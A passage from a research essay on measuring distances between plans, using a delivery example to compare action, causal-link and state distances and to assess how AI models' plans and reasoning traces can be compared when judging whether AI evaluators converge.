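| Uniqueness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmarks | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Subgoal order | 0 | 0 | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Actions, after simplification | 0 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |

The last row applies if someone has told the program to merge only the vans. Planners can find interchangeable objects automatically, and the one that Katz, Lee and colleagues used does something similar to speed up its search. A common test is whether swapping two names throughout the problem description leaves it unchanged. The vans pass because both start at D and neither appears in the goal. But N and S also pass, because each has one road to D and one to C. A program that merged everything it could would therefore also give P3 a distance of 0. To keep counting the choice of road as a difference, the firm would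 have to exclude N and S from the merging or add to the description whatever makes the roads different, such as a risk of flooding on one of them.

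## Strategy as a difference that matters to someone

Under the simplified action distance, only P3 differed from P1, because someone had told the program to merge the vans but not the roads. That instruction depended on knowing what the firm cares about, which the problem description does not include. Domain-independent distances, which work unchanged in any subject area, all lack this information because they use only the plans and the formal problem.

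### The argument from purpose

The argument against domain-independent distances is that whether a difference between plans matters depends on what someone wants the plans for, and the formal problem does not state this purpose. If so, two people with the same formal problem and the same pair of plans can rightly disagree about whether the plans are different strategies. A domain-independent formula has the same input for both people and gives the same distance, so it must be wrong for one of them.

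The delivery plans support the first premise. What counts as a different plan from P1 changes with the firm's main worry.

| The firm's worry | What it would compare | Plans that differ from P1 |
|---|---|---|
| The road through N may flood | Road the parcel takes | P3 |
| The customer refuses to pay in advance | Whether the invoice comes before delivery | P4 |
| Another job needs v2 at the depot | Where v2 ends up | P2, P5 |
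| The parcel must stay cold and only v2 is refrigerated | Van that carries the parcel | P2 |

The last row shows how much can depend on the van swap. If the vans are alike, P1 and P2 are the same strategy. If the parcel contains vaccines and only v2 is refrigerated, the choice of van determines whether the delivery is useful. But the problem description is the same in both cases, because it records only where the vans are. The action distance between P1 and P2 is therefore 0.89 in both cases, or 0 if the vans are merged.

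Real planning models have gaps like this. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) argues that robot planners cannot rely on having complete knowledge of their surroundings, partly because designers make mistakes. Such gaps are harder to handle than ordinary uncertainty because the planner has no record that anything is missing.

Every valid plan reaches the goal, so the goal cannot determine which of the remaining differences between plans matter. The second premise therefore holds even if the goal is a statement of purpose. Some planning problems also include costs or preferences, but these only partly determine which differences matter. *Multiple Plans are Better than One* points out that people's preferences may be private or too complex to model, so a stated objective may capture only part of what they want.

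Adding the missing fact is not enough either. "v2 is refrigerated" has the same form as "v2 is blue", and either would stop a program from treating the vans as interchangeable. The modeller would also have to specify that refrigeration matters, for example by making it a precondition of unloading. P1 would then be invalid, but only because the modeller had supplied the purpose.

The argument shows only that no formula is right for every user. A formula could still be right for most users most of the time.

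### Betting on basic differences

Nguyen and colleagues defend domain-independent distances by arguing, roughly, that a varied set of plans is more likely to be spread evenly over the user's possible preferences, and so to include a plan close to what the user wants. A single misleading pair, such as P1 and P2, does not refute this claim, because the claim is about what is likely for a whole set of plans.

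They do not treat these distances as a substitute for knowing what the user wants. For users whose preferences are partly known, such as their business traveller, they instead consider a range of possible trade-offs and look for a set of plans that represents the best choices across that range.

To test their claim directly, researchers could ask users to rank many plans for a purpose of their own, then check whether sets chosen for large distances between plans contain a user's favourite more often than random sets of the same size. The plans in both sets should be about equally long, so that padding does not affect the result. The advantage should also appear in several subject areas.

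A distance formula could be useful for filling a list of options and still be unreliable for comparing AI evaluators, which requires stronger evidence. A claim that two evaluators had the same idea is about one particular pair of plans, so the distance has to match people's judgements pair by pair.

### Comparing plans by their results

If the purpose is known, one option is to measure the results that matter for it. Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, score each plan on several criteria and scale every score to lie between 0 and 1. If eᵢ(p) is the score of plan p on criterion i, the distance between plans p and q is

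√[(e₁(p) − e₁(q))² + … + (eₖ(p) − eₖ(q))²]

This is the straight-line distance between two points. The travel-planning experiments used three criteria (cost, time and kilometres covered), so the largest possible distance was √3, or about 1.73.

Suppose P1 and P3 cost the same, but the road through S scores 0.3 higher for time and 0.4 higher for kilometres. The distance between the two plans is then √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. P2 is at distance 0 from P1 if the two vans cost the same to run. P4 is also at distance 0 from P1, because sending the invoice early changes none of the three scores.

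Myers and Lee chose this approach because differences in the form of plans, such as their length, may not matter to a user. They also note that users want different kinds of variety. A budget traveller might want to see a range of prices, while a business traveller might want ways to collect frequent-flier points.

To generate varied plans, they added a description of the options in terms a traveller would recognise. For example, it ranks hotels above motels and motels above campsites for comfort, and the other way round for affordability. To produce four plans, their program divides each ranking into four intervals and randomly assigns each plan one interval from each ranking. One plan might aim for low prices and moderate comfort. The planner prefers options in the assigned intervals but can use others if necessary.

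Myers and Lee compared this method with making planning decisions at random. They generated 100 sets of each size from two to nine plans, using several combinations of affordability, comfort and time efficiency. For sets of two to six plans, the guided plans were farther apart and covered the range of possible scores better. The quality of the sets also varied much less, so a user was less likely to get a poor selection. These advantages faded for larger sets.

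The test somewhat favoured their method, because a planner told to vary affordability will tend to vary cost, which was one of the three criteria. Myers and Lee acknowledge this link and consider it natural, since both are meant to reflect what users care about. They did not ask travellers whether the plans seemed different.

Comparing results can also hide a difference of approach. A train journey and a flight with the same cost, duration and length would be at distance 0, although a rail strike would stop only the train. Two evaluators who proposed these journeys would appear to have converged completely.

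### Testing plans in a game

Coman and Muñoz-Avila wanted to use knowledge of the subject without writing such an extensive description. They call a distance quantitative if it treats any two different actions as equally far apart, and qualitative if it depends on what the actions mean. A quantitative distance treats attacking with a battering ram as being as different from attacking with a catapult as it is from building fortifications. A qualitative distance can count the ram and the catapult as the same kind of attack.

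They tested both kinds in Wargus, a strategy game in which the same plan can have different outcomes. Their qualitative distance was 1 if two plans attacked with different types of unit, such as archers, and 0 if they used the same type. The quantitative distance was the number of actions that appeared in only one of the two plans. A third planner made some of its choices at random.

For each of five game scenarios, each planner produced three sets of four plans. Coman and Muñoz-Avila ran every plan four times, averaged its game scores, and counted the distinct averages in each set. The table gives the mean of these counts over each planner's 15 sets.

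| How the planner varied its plans | Distinct scores per set of four |
|---|---|
| Type of attacking unit | 3.2 |
| Number of unshared actions | 2.3 |
| Some random choices | 1.1 |

Varying the actions produced twice as many distinct scores as random choices did, which gives Nguyen and colleagues some support. Using one simple piece of knowledge about the game produced even more distinct scores. It also led to shorter plans on average, whereas the planner that varied actions often added unnecessary ones to increase the distance.

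However, game scores were not a neutral test. Coman and Muñoz-Avila chose unit type partly because the number of points lost with a unit depends on its type, so varying unit type was likely to vary the scores. Counting distinct scores also ignores how far apart they are, and two quite different tactics can lead to the same score.

### Letting the modeller list what counts

*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the distance between plans with a list of features. The person who models the problem chooses the features and their possible values, which together form a grid. Each cell is called a behaviour, and plans in the same cell count as equivalent. The diversity of a set of plans is the number of cells it covers. To find varied plans, the planner finds one plan, forbids its cell and searches again.

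The main example is a problem in which rovers collect soil, rock and image samples. The modeller cares about how many rovers a plan uses and the order in which it collects the samples. One set of three plans scores higher than another on both action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29), but it covers two cells while the other covers three. The cells also show how two plans differ, which a single distance score cannot do.

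Abdelwahed and colleagues provide three ready-made features: the number of actions, the number of resources used and the order in which a plan achieves its goals. P1, P2 and P3 fall in the same cell if the resources are vans, because each has five actions, one van and delivery before the invoice. P4 achieves its goals in a different order, and P5 differs in its length and number of vans. The firm would have to add the parcel's road to the list of features to distinguish P3.

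Their experiments provide some indirect evidence about the claim of Nguyen and colleagues. They took plans from FI, Katz and Sohrabi's planner, and selected five per problem in two ways. One selection was simply the first five, and the other maximised the action distances between the plans. For comparison, they used SymK, a planner that does not try to vary its plans. On the 393 problems included in the comparison, where all the plans were as short as possible, the selections covered these numbers of cells:

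| Five plans per problem | Mean number of cells covered |
|---|---|
| First five from FI | 3.3 |
| Five from FI chosen by action distance | 3.2 |
| Five from SymK | 2.5 |

Choosing plans by action distance was therefore no better than taking the first five. With plans up to about twice the shortest length, the figures were almost the same, at 3.4, 3.4 and 2.5. One likely reason is that action distance ignores order, while one of the features is the order of the goals. The result counts against the claim only if these features are a fair substitute for what users care about.

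Abdelwahed and colleagues interpret FI's lead over SymK as evidence that counting cells measures diversity. This assumes that FI's plans are more varied in ways that matter, which is the point in question. On 131 problems, their own planner covered an average of 4.3 cells, against 2.5 for FI with plans chosen by action distance. But their planner searched for the same cells used to score it, and it found five shortest plans for only 213 of the 1,450 problems, compared with 404 for FI with that selection method.

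In 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues tried behaviour planning on stories, cities and games. For an Aladdin story with five characters, the only feature was who is married at the end, and the planner produced three stories with different outcomes. For the town of St Andrews, it proposed two sets of land-use changes, one of which led to a more varied mix of uses than the other. In part of a Super Mario level, it found one way through that kills an enemy and another that avoids it.

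As these examples show, whether two plans count as different depends on the chosen features. Two stories that reach the same marriage by entirely different plots would count as the same. The city plans' scores are grouped into bands, so 20 and 21 out of 100 count as different but 21 and 29 do not. Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the features themselves, acting as the experts, and report no tests with authors, town planners or players. They acknowledge that designing features takes effort and suggest learning them from data or users' feedback.

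Abdelwahed and colleagues also let the user decide which differences count in Polyscene. An analyst lists the facts whose final values should distinguish one future from another, and the program returns one scenario for each combination of values it can reach. In an example with six countries, the facts are whether each of the 15 pairs is at war. The program found eight combinations, involving five of the pairs. Those five include all three wars that broke out among the six countries between 2021 and 2025. This tests whether the scenarios cover what happened, but analysts might still disagree about whether two scenarios call for different preparations.

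### How people rate a robot's plans

Game scores and chosen features are indirect ways to find out what matters to people. Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, tested whether the three classic distances could predict people's ratings of plans. They wanted robots to behave explicably, meaning as people expect them to.

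Twenty experienced drivers rated 40 plans generated for a simulated self-driving car, some of which included bad driving such as changing lanes without signalling. Each driver rated eight plans, so every plan had four ratings. The drivers marked each action as explicable or not, and a plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable.

The drivers also answered questions about how such a car should behave. Kulkarni and colleagues used the answers to write a second planning model, and a planner used that model to generate the plans people would expect. They then measured the distance from each of the car's plans to the expected one and fitted linear regressions to predict the scores from these distances. A negative weight means plans farther from the expected plan had lower scores.

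| Distances in the formula | Weight | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −0.33 | 10.1% |
| Causal links | −0.23 | 7.1% |
| States | −0.52 | 27.5% |
| All three | actions 0.21, links −0.06, states −0.63 | 28.0% |

State distance was the best single predictor, and adding the other two barely improved the fit. This makes sense for driving, where timing matters. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that moves into the left lane and only then turns on its left indicator. A plan that signals first can contain the same actions, making the action distance 0, even though the states along the way differ.

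The three distances overlap, so each weight in the combined formula describes only what that distance adds once the other two are known. The positive weight for actions therefore does not mean that people liked unexpected actions. The weak result for causal links may also be due to the paper's unusual definition, which links each action only to the next one.

Even the combined formula left 72% of the variation in scores unexplained. Kulkarni and colleagues then used a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture more complicated relationships. Its fit after training was 87%, but a random forest can fit 160 ratings of 40 plans closely without predicting ratings of new plans nearly as well.

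The drivers saw the car's plan and judged whether its actions made sense, not whether it differed from the expected plan, which the researchers constructed. A person can find two very different plans equally sensible, or reject two similar plans for the same mistake. A dispatcher who expected P1 might not be surprised by P3, whose state distance from P1 is only 0.10, but still consider the other road a different strategy if N is likely to flood.

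### How readers compare stories

Research on story plans comes closer to using people's own judgments of difference. Amos-Binks and colleagues compare plans by their summaries, which record the characters' goals as well as the main events. To support this method, they cite an experiment by Kypridemou and Michael in which people judged two stories to be more similar when one summary fit both.

In one example, an astronaut is trying to make peace with an alien when the planet's surface begins to erupt. She teleports to safety in one plan but not the other. The two plans are 0.11 apart by actions and 0 by causal links, but 0.50 apart by summaries, because only one includes her decision to save herself.

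Averaging can hide such disagreements. Across all pairs of the 10,000 plans that Amos-Binks and colleagues generated for this story, the mean distance was 0.325 by actions, 0.305 by causal links and 0.313 by summaries. A researcher who saw only these means might think the three measures were interchangeable.

Amos-Binks and colleagues had not tested their distance on readers. Farrell, Fisher and Ware later did so in *Salience Vectors for Measuring Distance between Stories* (2022), where they also tested a measure of their own. It estimates how prominent each character, time, place, goal and event is in a reader's mind at the end of a story. Each of these has a value of 1 when an event involves it, and the value halves with each later event that does not. The distance between two stories depends on how much these values differ.

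For example, in one story Tom walks to a crossroads by day and a bandit attacks him. In another, Tom waits until night and then the same thing happens. Each action includes the time of day, so the stories share no actions and their action distance is 1. Farrell and colleagues' measure gives a distance of only 0.30.

Farrell and colleagues used 58 short stories about Tom's attempt to fetch a potion. Participants read a reference story and two others, then chose which of the two was more similar to the reference or, in another version of the task, more different from it. The researchers counted how often each measure matched the participants' choices. Their own measure was at least as accurate as every alternative they tried, and significantly more accurate than comparing summaries.

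They also varied the weight of each kind of information. The most accurate versions gave little or no weight to the time of day. That may be specific to these stories, since darkness could be essential in a story about a burglary.

These participants compared plans but had no practical use for them. Their answers show which of two stories seemed closer to a third, but not how large a difference must be before two plans count as different strategies. To ask dispatchers the same question about P1, P2 and P3, a researcher would first have to tell them whether the concern was a flood or a parcel that must stay cold.

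## Turning an AI model's planning trace into something that can be compared

Planning programs return lists of formal actions, which a distance formula can use directly. An AI model's planning trace usually mixes prose and actions, so anyone comparing two traces has to decide which part to compare and then convert that part into actions, states or causal links.

### Plan, reasoning text and computation

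Suppose two evaluators both return P1. Before giving the plan, one writes that the road through S would also work but that N seems simpler. The other never mentions S. The distance between the plans is 0, but only one of the reasoning texts mentions an alternative.

The numerical operations inside the model, called its computation, produce every word of the text and every action in the plan. Two models could write the same text after different computations, and their texts could differ even if their computations were similar.

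Plan distances apply directly only to the final plan. Reasoning text may contain abandoned routes, corrections and repeated checks, so it has no single sequence of actions. The model's computation consists of numbers, with no list of actions to extract. A distance of 0 between two final plans therefore doesn't show that the evaluators reached them in the same way, which would require other evidence.

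### From text to distances

Suppose an evaluator answers, "Put the parcel in van 1, take the northern road to the customer, hand it over and send the bill." To compare this answer with another, a program has to translate it into formal actions, check that the plan works, simulate the states, extract the causal links and compute the distances. An error at any of these steps can make two plans look more alike or more different than they are.

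The translation should give P1, with "take the northern road" becoming two drives. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) uses fixed rules for this step. For example, its program accepts both "t0" and "truck0" as names for the same truck. Without such a rule, one evaluator's "v1" and another's "van1" would count as different vans, and two identical plans would be 8/9 apart.

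Rules that are too generous instead hide real differences between plans. If the firm can send its invoice by email or by post, a translator that turns both into "invoice" makes the two methods look the same. A translator that fills in N whenever an answer leaves out the road makes vague answers identical to P1.

An AI model can handle freer phrasing than fixed rules can, but it may also correct mistakes, for instance by moving the loading before the drive. If one model translates every evaluator's answer, its tendencies will make the answers more alike. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested models on a related task, translating descriptions of planning problems into a structured format. Two large models made no omissions or additions. A third, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, left out more than six elements on average and invented more than six.

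One way to measure such errors is to reword a known plan several times and translate each version. All the distances between the translations should be 0. If they average 0.15, a distance of 0.15 between two evaluators could be due to translation errors alone.

A fault at this stage can also look like convergence between models. On the harder of two sets of block-stacking problems that Armony and colleagues gave to models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plans from prompts in ordinary language with one worked example, and their average scores on a dozen measures were identical to two decimal places. When the prompts used formal notation, or used ordinary language and showed how to keep track of the state, 90% to 100% of their plans for the same set were valid. Models from three companies are unlikely to fail so identically independently, so a fault in the prompt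 or the parser seems a more likely explanation.

The next step is to check the plan, usually with VAL, a standard program that tests whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. VAL relies on the formal problem description, so a mistake there can distort the comparison. If the description left out the road through S, VAL would reject every plan that used it, and the remaining plans would look too similar. VAL could also accept an unworkable plan if the description left out a precondition, and that plan would then count as a real alternative.

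The simulator relies on the same description. If the description omitted the fact that a van leaves one place when it drives to another, v1 would count as being at D, N and C at once after passing through N. The state-sequence distance between P1 and P3 would rise from 0.10 to 0.27, because the choice of road would affect every later state.

Extracting causal links from an invalid plan requires a fixed rule for choosing between possible suppliers of a fact and a check for whether a later action has undone that fact. Borrajo and Veloso's backward procedure can omit the check when a plan is valid. Skipping it for an invalid plan produces links that do not exist and can hide the plan's mistake.

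One early translation error can affect all three distances by different amounts. If the translator missed the drive from D to N in P1, the translated plan would be 0.20 from the true plan by actions and 0.25 by causal links. The state distance would be 0.80 under the full-difference rule, because the simulation would stop after the loading.

### How well current models plan

How to treat invalid plans matters because models still often produced them in 2025. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on 93 problems in five subject areas. The two best models solved 63.4%, compared with 97.8% for Fast Downward, a conventional planner. One of those two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, returned plans of 39 actions on average, of which only the first 20 could be carried out.

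Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with 2026 models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems in eight subject areas. They also replaced every meaningful name with a random string to see whether the models relied on familiar words. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while each conventional planner had 30 minutes.

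| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which won the 2023 planning competition's track for finding any valid plan. Some problems involved stacking as many as 477 blocks, and one valid plan that GPT-5 found had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, of which LAMA solved 34.

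Some models now rarely fail on smaller problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without help from a planner, solved an average of 97% of the problems in four sets from PlanBench, a common test.

Armony and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that AI models are still far less reliable than conventional planners. They generated plans with eight models between June and September 2026. On average, only 3.55 actions per plan could be carried out, although the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47 actions. But these averages include small models and the suspect prompts. With prompts in formal notation, at least 99% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were valid on four of the five problem sets. On the fifth and easiest set, only 28% were valid, which again suggests a problem with the test rather than the model's planning.

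The two studies suggest that the best models can solve most moderately sized problems written in formal notation but still fail on many large ones. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what models can now do. Anyone comparing plans from hard problems, small models or loosely worded prompts will still have to deal with many invalid plans.

### What to do with invalid plans

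A plan can fail because one of its actions is impossible or because it never reaches the goal, and the second failure can be common even when the first is rare. In Armony and colleagues' tests on problems about pointing satellites, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans could be carried out in full, but only 39% reached the goal.

Plan X contains an impossible action. It is P1 with its first two steps swapped, so v1 leaves for N without the parcel and the loading fails.

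The action distance between X and P1 is 0, but their causal links show the mistake. Loading requires v1 to be at D, but the drive makes this false and no later action makes it true again. X therefore has only seven of P1's eight causal links, which gives a distance of 1/8. The simulator can record only one state before the failure. The state-sequence distance is 0.96 under the full-difference rule and 0.75 under the waiting rule.

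Researchers can discard such a plan, cut it off at the failure or repair it. The table shows how far X is from P1 when the plan is cut off and when it is repaired, with one row for each of two possible repairs.

| Treatment of X | Actions | Causal links | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as written | 0 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Cut it at the failure | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Repair it by swapping the first two steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
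| Repair it by having a planner continue from the failure | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Cutting keeps only the actions before the failure, here a single drive. This makes X look almost entirely different from P1, although the two differ only in the order of two steps. If a plan fails at its first action, nothing is left to compare. In Armony and colleagues' tests, 58.3% of the invalid plans failed this way, though the suspect prompts account for some of them. For two empty plans, the action-set formula gives 0 divided by 0. A program that treats the result as a distance of 0 would count all such failures as identical.

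Repairing a plan can give very different results depending on the method. Swapping two steps turns X into P1. A planner that continues from the failure would instead use v2, which is still at the depot, because bringing v1 back would take an extra drive. The repaired plan would then use a different van from the one the evaluator chose.

Armony and colleagues use a planner to complete a model's failed plans in order to measure how much the model contributed, not to compare the plans. In 60.46% of cases the model's plan contributed nothing and the planner had to supply the whole plan, so comparing plans repaired this way would mostly mean comparing the planner's own plans with each other.

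They also try shifting the order of the actions and renaming objects consistently throughout a plan. This fixed more plans from 2025 models than from 2026 ones. They think this may be because the older models were adapting examples from their prompts or training. When comparing evaluators, renaming objects carries the same risk as merging interchangeable ones, because it could remove the choice of road.

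Discarding invalid plans is the simplest policy, and it makes sense when the aim is to count solved problems, as it was for Corrêa and colleagues. But it can be seriously misleading when the aim is to measure how alike evaluators are. Suppose six of ten evaluators return the invalid plan X and the other four return valid plans, one for each combination of van and road, with the invoice last. The mean action distance over all pairs is 0.42, and discarding the six invalid plans raises it to 0.78. The evaluators then look highly varied, although most of them made the same mistake. This is a realistic danger because models often share mistakes.

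It is better to report the action distance for all the plans as written, and all three distances separately for the valid ones. Recording the first missing fact in each failed plan, and the action that needed it, also helps. For example, X lacks "v1 at D" for loading. A plan with the same mistake on the road through S would lack the same fact for the same action, which would show that the two evaluators made the same error on different routes.

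Some answers yield no plan to compare. Armony and colleagues expected 16,000 plans but had to drop 5,479 because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the parser could not read. If one evaluator loses many more answers than another, comparing the rest may be unfair, so a study should report the number lost for each.

### Comparing models' plans with people's

In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) applied several distances to plans from AI models and people. They wanted a household robot to turn a short command, such as one to tell a roommate about a phone call, into the steps a person would choose. They started with 40 action sequences written by crowdworkers and prepared three one-sentence summaries of each. Models then had to produce an action sequence from each summary.

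The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, Phi-4, and versions of Phi-4 and the smaller Mistral 7B that they had trained further on household tasks. They compared each model's sequences with the human ones by number of unshared actions, edit distance (here also allowing replacements), final state and length. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the models were equally close to the human sequences.

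| Measure | All four models | Pairs of models that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared actions | p = 0.080 | Phi-4 and Sonnet |
| Edits | p = 0.048 | Phi-4 and Sonnet |
| Final state | p < 0.001 | Mistral and Phi-4, Mistral and Sonnet, further-trained Phi-4 and Sonnet |
| Length | not significant | none |

Sonnet tended to come closest to the human sequences, but which models differ depends on the measure. Sonnet and the original Phi-4 differ in their actions but not significantly in the final states they produce, while the reverse is true of Mistral and the original Phi-4.

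With only 40 sequences, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally human-like. The conversion to formal actions may also have hidden some differences. The program removed actions that it could not match to the robot's abilities, that involved objects not in the house, or that repeated the previous step. When computing final states, it ignored impossible actions, such as grabbing a car, and used a planner to fill in missing steps. A model that made such mistakes could end up with the same final state as one that did not.

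### Comparing reasoning text as a search

Reasoning text often looks like a search, since it may include a proposed route, a problem with that route and a return to an earlier step. One could list the options discussed in each evaluator's text and apply the action-set formula to the lists. If one list contains N and S and another contains only N, they share one of two options, so their distance is 1/2. This distance measures a difference between the texts, which reflects a difference between the searches only if the texts record how the models found their plans.

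*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested whether the search a model writes out has to be correct, or even relevant, to be useful. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes, using examples that included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the square with the smallest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Because its steps follow exact rules, a program could check every line the models wrote, which is hardly possible with ordinary prose.

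Models trained on correct search records solved far more mazes than models trained only on the solutions, but they often wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each search was unrelated to its maze. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

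Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models more accurate but did not reliably make their written searches more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. The length of the search also had little to do with the difficulty of the maze. *Position* (2025) argues that if training on correct searches doesn't guarantee valid ones, there is little reason to expect that rewarding correct answers will.

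These experiments show that search-like text can improve a model's answers even when it isn't a valid account of how to reach them. They don't show that this always happens, because the models were tiny by current standards and learned an artificial notation from scratch, whereas large models learn from prose in which the reasoning usually bears on the conclusion. The finding is a reason to test whether a large model's text reflects its computation, but it doesn't rule that out.

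Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later studied larger models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked the models whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct verdict from a model's internal activity. The probe was right 66% of the time, and the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model's verdict was wrong. This figure rose to 45% for questions about the state that follows an action.

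The models' internal activity therefore contained information that their answers did not reflect. The models may not have used that information, however. The researchers trained the probe on correct verdicts, and a classifier can find patterns that play no part in producing an answer. The study also tested only verdicts, not reasoning text, and only models with publicly available weights. Even so, it is evidence against treating what a model writes as a full record of its computation.

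Reasoning text from a leading model can still be informative. Corrêa and colleagues read what Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote while solving block-stacking problems. The text often described the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. It is easy to check whether a plan follows this strategy, because the plan would have to contain the corresponding actions.

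Other statements are harder to interpret. When the problems used random names, Gemini's text regularly identified four of the eight subject areas from their structure, including a puzzle about pushing boxes, but never the other four. The random names reduced the number of problems solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the areas the text identified and from 141 to 134 in the rest. If recognising a problem helped, the loss might have been smaller in the first group. However, the areas differ in other ways, so recognition may still have helped, and the text alone is not enough to tell.

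The same caution applies when two evaluators both write that they considered S and rejected it because N was simpler. Their justifications match, but either model might have settled on N before writing anything about S. Comparing written steps can still be useful. The weighting by shared steps that Parulekar and colleagues proposed requires only that similar text correlate with correct answers, even if the text doesn't reflect the computation.

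Before claiming that two evaluators followed the same reasoning path, a researcher needs to test whether the text affects the plan. The researcher could replace the sentence rejecting S with a statement that N is flooded, have each model continue from the edited text, and see whether its plan changes. If neither plan changes, the written comparison of the roads probably had little effect on the choice. If both change, the text affects both plans, but the models may still process it differently.

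## Inferring convergence among AI evaluators from plan distances

Even when every evaluator's answer is a formal plan, whether the evaluators converged depends on the distance measure, the method of combining distances between pairs of plans, and the baseline for comparison. Changing any of these can reverse the conclusion.

### Two panels, two conclusions

Suppose two panels of three evaluators solve the delivery problem. The first panel returns P1, P4 and P5, which all carry the parcel in v1 through N. The second returns P1 once and P3 twice, so one plan takes the parcel through N and two take it through S.

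| Mean distance between plans | First panel (P1, P4, P5) | Second panel (P1, P3, P3) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Causal links | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| States | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The first panel looks much more converged than the second when measured by action and causal-link distances, but much less converged when measured by state-sequence distance. A researcher could therefore report either panel as the more converged one without making an arithmetic error.

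P5's extra step does not cause the reversal. The waiting rule lowers the first panel's state distance only to 0.58, and time warping lowers it to 0.43, while the second panel's stays at 0.07. Of the van, road and timetable, the first panel disagrees only on the timetable and the second only on the road. If the road through N may flood, the first panel's agreement on the road is the more worrying one, and the state distance hides it.

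Research on the text that models write shows a similar reversal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared open-ended answers from five families of models released between 2024 and 2026. They used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a whole text as a list of numbers, and a measure that matches texts sentence by sentence. Over the two years, the distance between different models' answers fell by 10.0% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence matching.

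Qiu and colleagues had some evidence for preferring one of these results, because they had also asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.61 with sentence matching and 0.42 with embeddings. Dispatchers' ratings of how similar plans are could help choose between plan distances in the same way.

### Combining the distances between pairs

A panel of three has three pairs of plans, and a panel of ten has 45. Katz and Sohrabi score a set of plans by the minimum or the average of its pairwise distances, as do Benke, Miller and colleagues (2023) in *Diverse, Top-k, and Top-Quality Planning Over Simulators*. The maximum is another option.

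| Distances within the panel | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, actions | 0 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Second panel, actions | 0 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| First panel, states | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Second panel, states | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Both panels have a minimum action distance of 0, because each contains a pair of plans with the same actions. The minimum is a poor measure of convergence because it depends only on the closest pair. The twenty shortest delivery plans contain only four different sets of actions, so among any five evaluators who return shortest plans, at least two will use the same set and the minimum will be 0. The minimum makes sense in diverse planning, where a near-copy takes a place that a different plan could fill.

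The maximum has the opposite weakness. If nine evaluators return P1 and one returns P2, the maximum action distance is 0.89, but the mean is 0.18.

The mean uses every pair of plans but can hide groups among the evaluators. Six evaluators who split evenly between P1 and P3, disagreeing over the road, have a mean action distance of 0.34. Five who return P1 and one who returns P2 have nearly the same mean, 0.30.

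Sorting the plans into groups would show the difference. In *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*, Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues (2016) did this with plans that represented possible explanations for suspicious activity on a computer network. Their planner first finds the highest-quality plans, many of which are nearly identical. It then groups those whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so an analyst needs to read only one plan from each group.

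If plans less than 0.5 apart count as similar, the first panel of evaluators forms one group by action distance and the second forms two. By state distance, the first forms two groups and the second forms one, so grouping reproduces the reversal. If the threshold rises to 0.6, the second panel also forms a single group by action distance, and the result no longer shows the disagreement over the road.

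The rule for joining a group can matter as much as the threshold. Sohrabi and colleagues tried three rules. Center-Link compares a new plan only with the group's representative, Single-Link requires it to be close to any one member, and Average-Link requires it to be close to the members on average. With the first panel's state distances and a threshold of 0.7, P1 and P4 form a group because they are 0.48 apart. P5 is 0.67 from P4 but 0.80 from P1, so it joins under Single-Link but not under Average-Link. Under Center-Link, it joins only if P4 is the representative.

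In Sohrabi and colleagues' tests, the Average-Link joining rule produced the most groups, but no rule was clearly best at picking out varied plans. A study of evaluators should therefore choose its joining rule before looking at the plans and report the groups at several thresholds.

### How alike would unrelated evaluators be?

To interpret a distance of 0.38, one needs to know what distance to expect between evaluators with nothing in common. The simplest baseline is two evaluators who each pick at random among the twenty shortest plans. They would choose the same road half the time and the same set of actions a quarter of the time.

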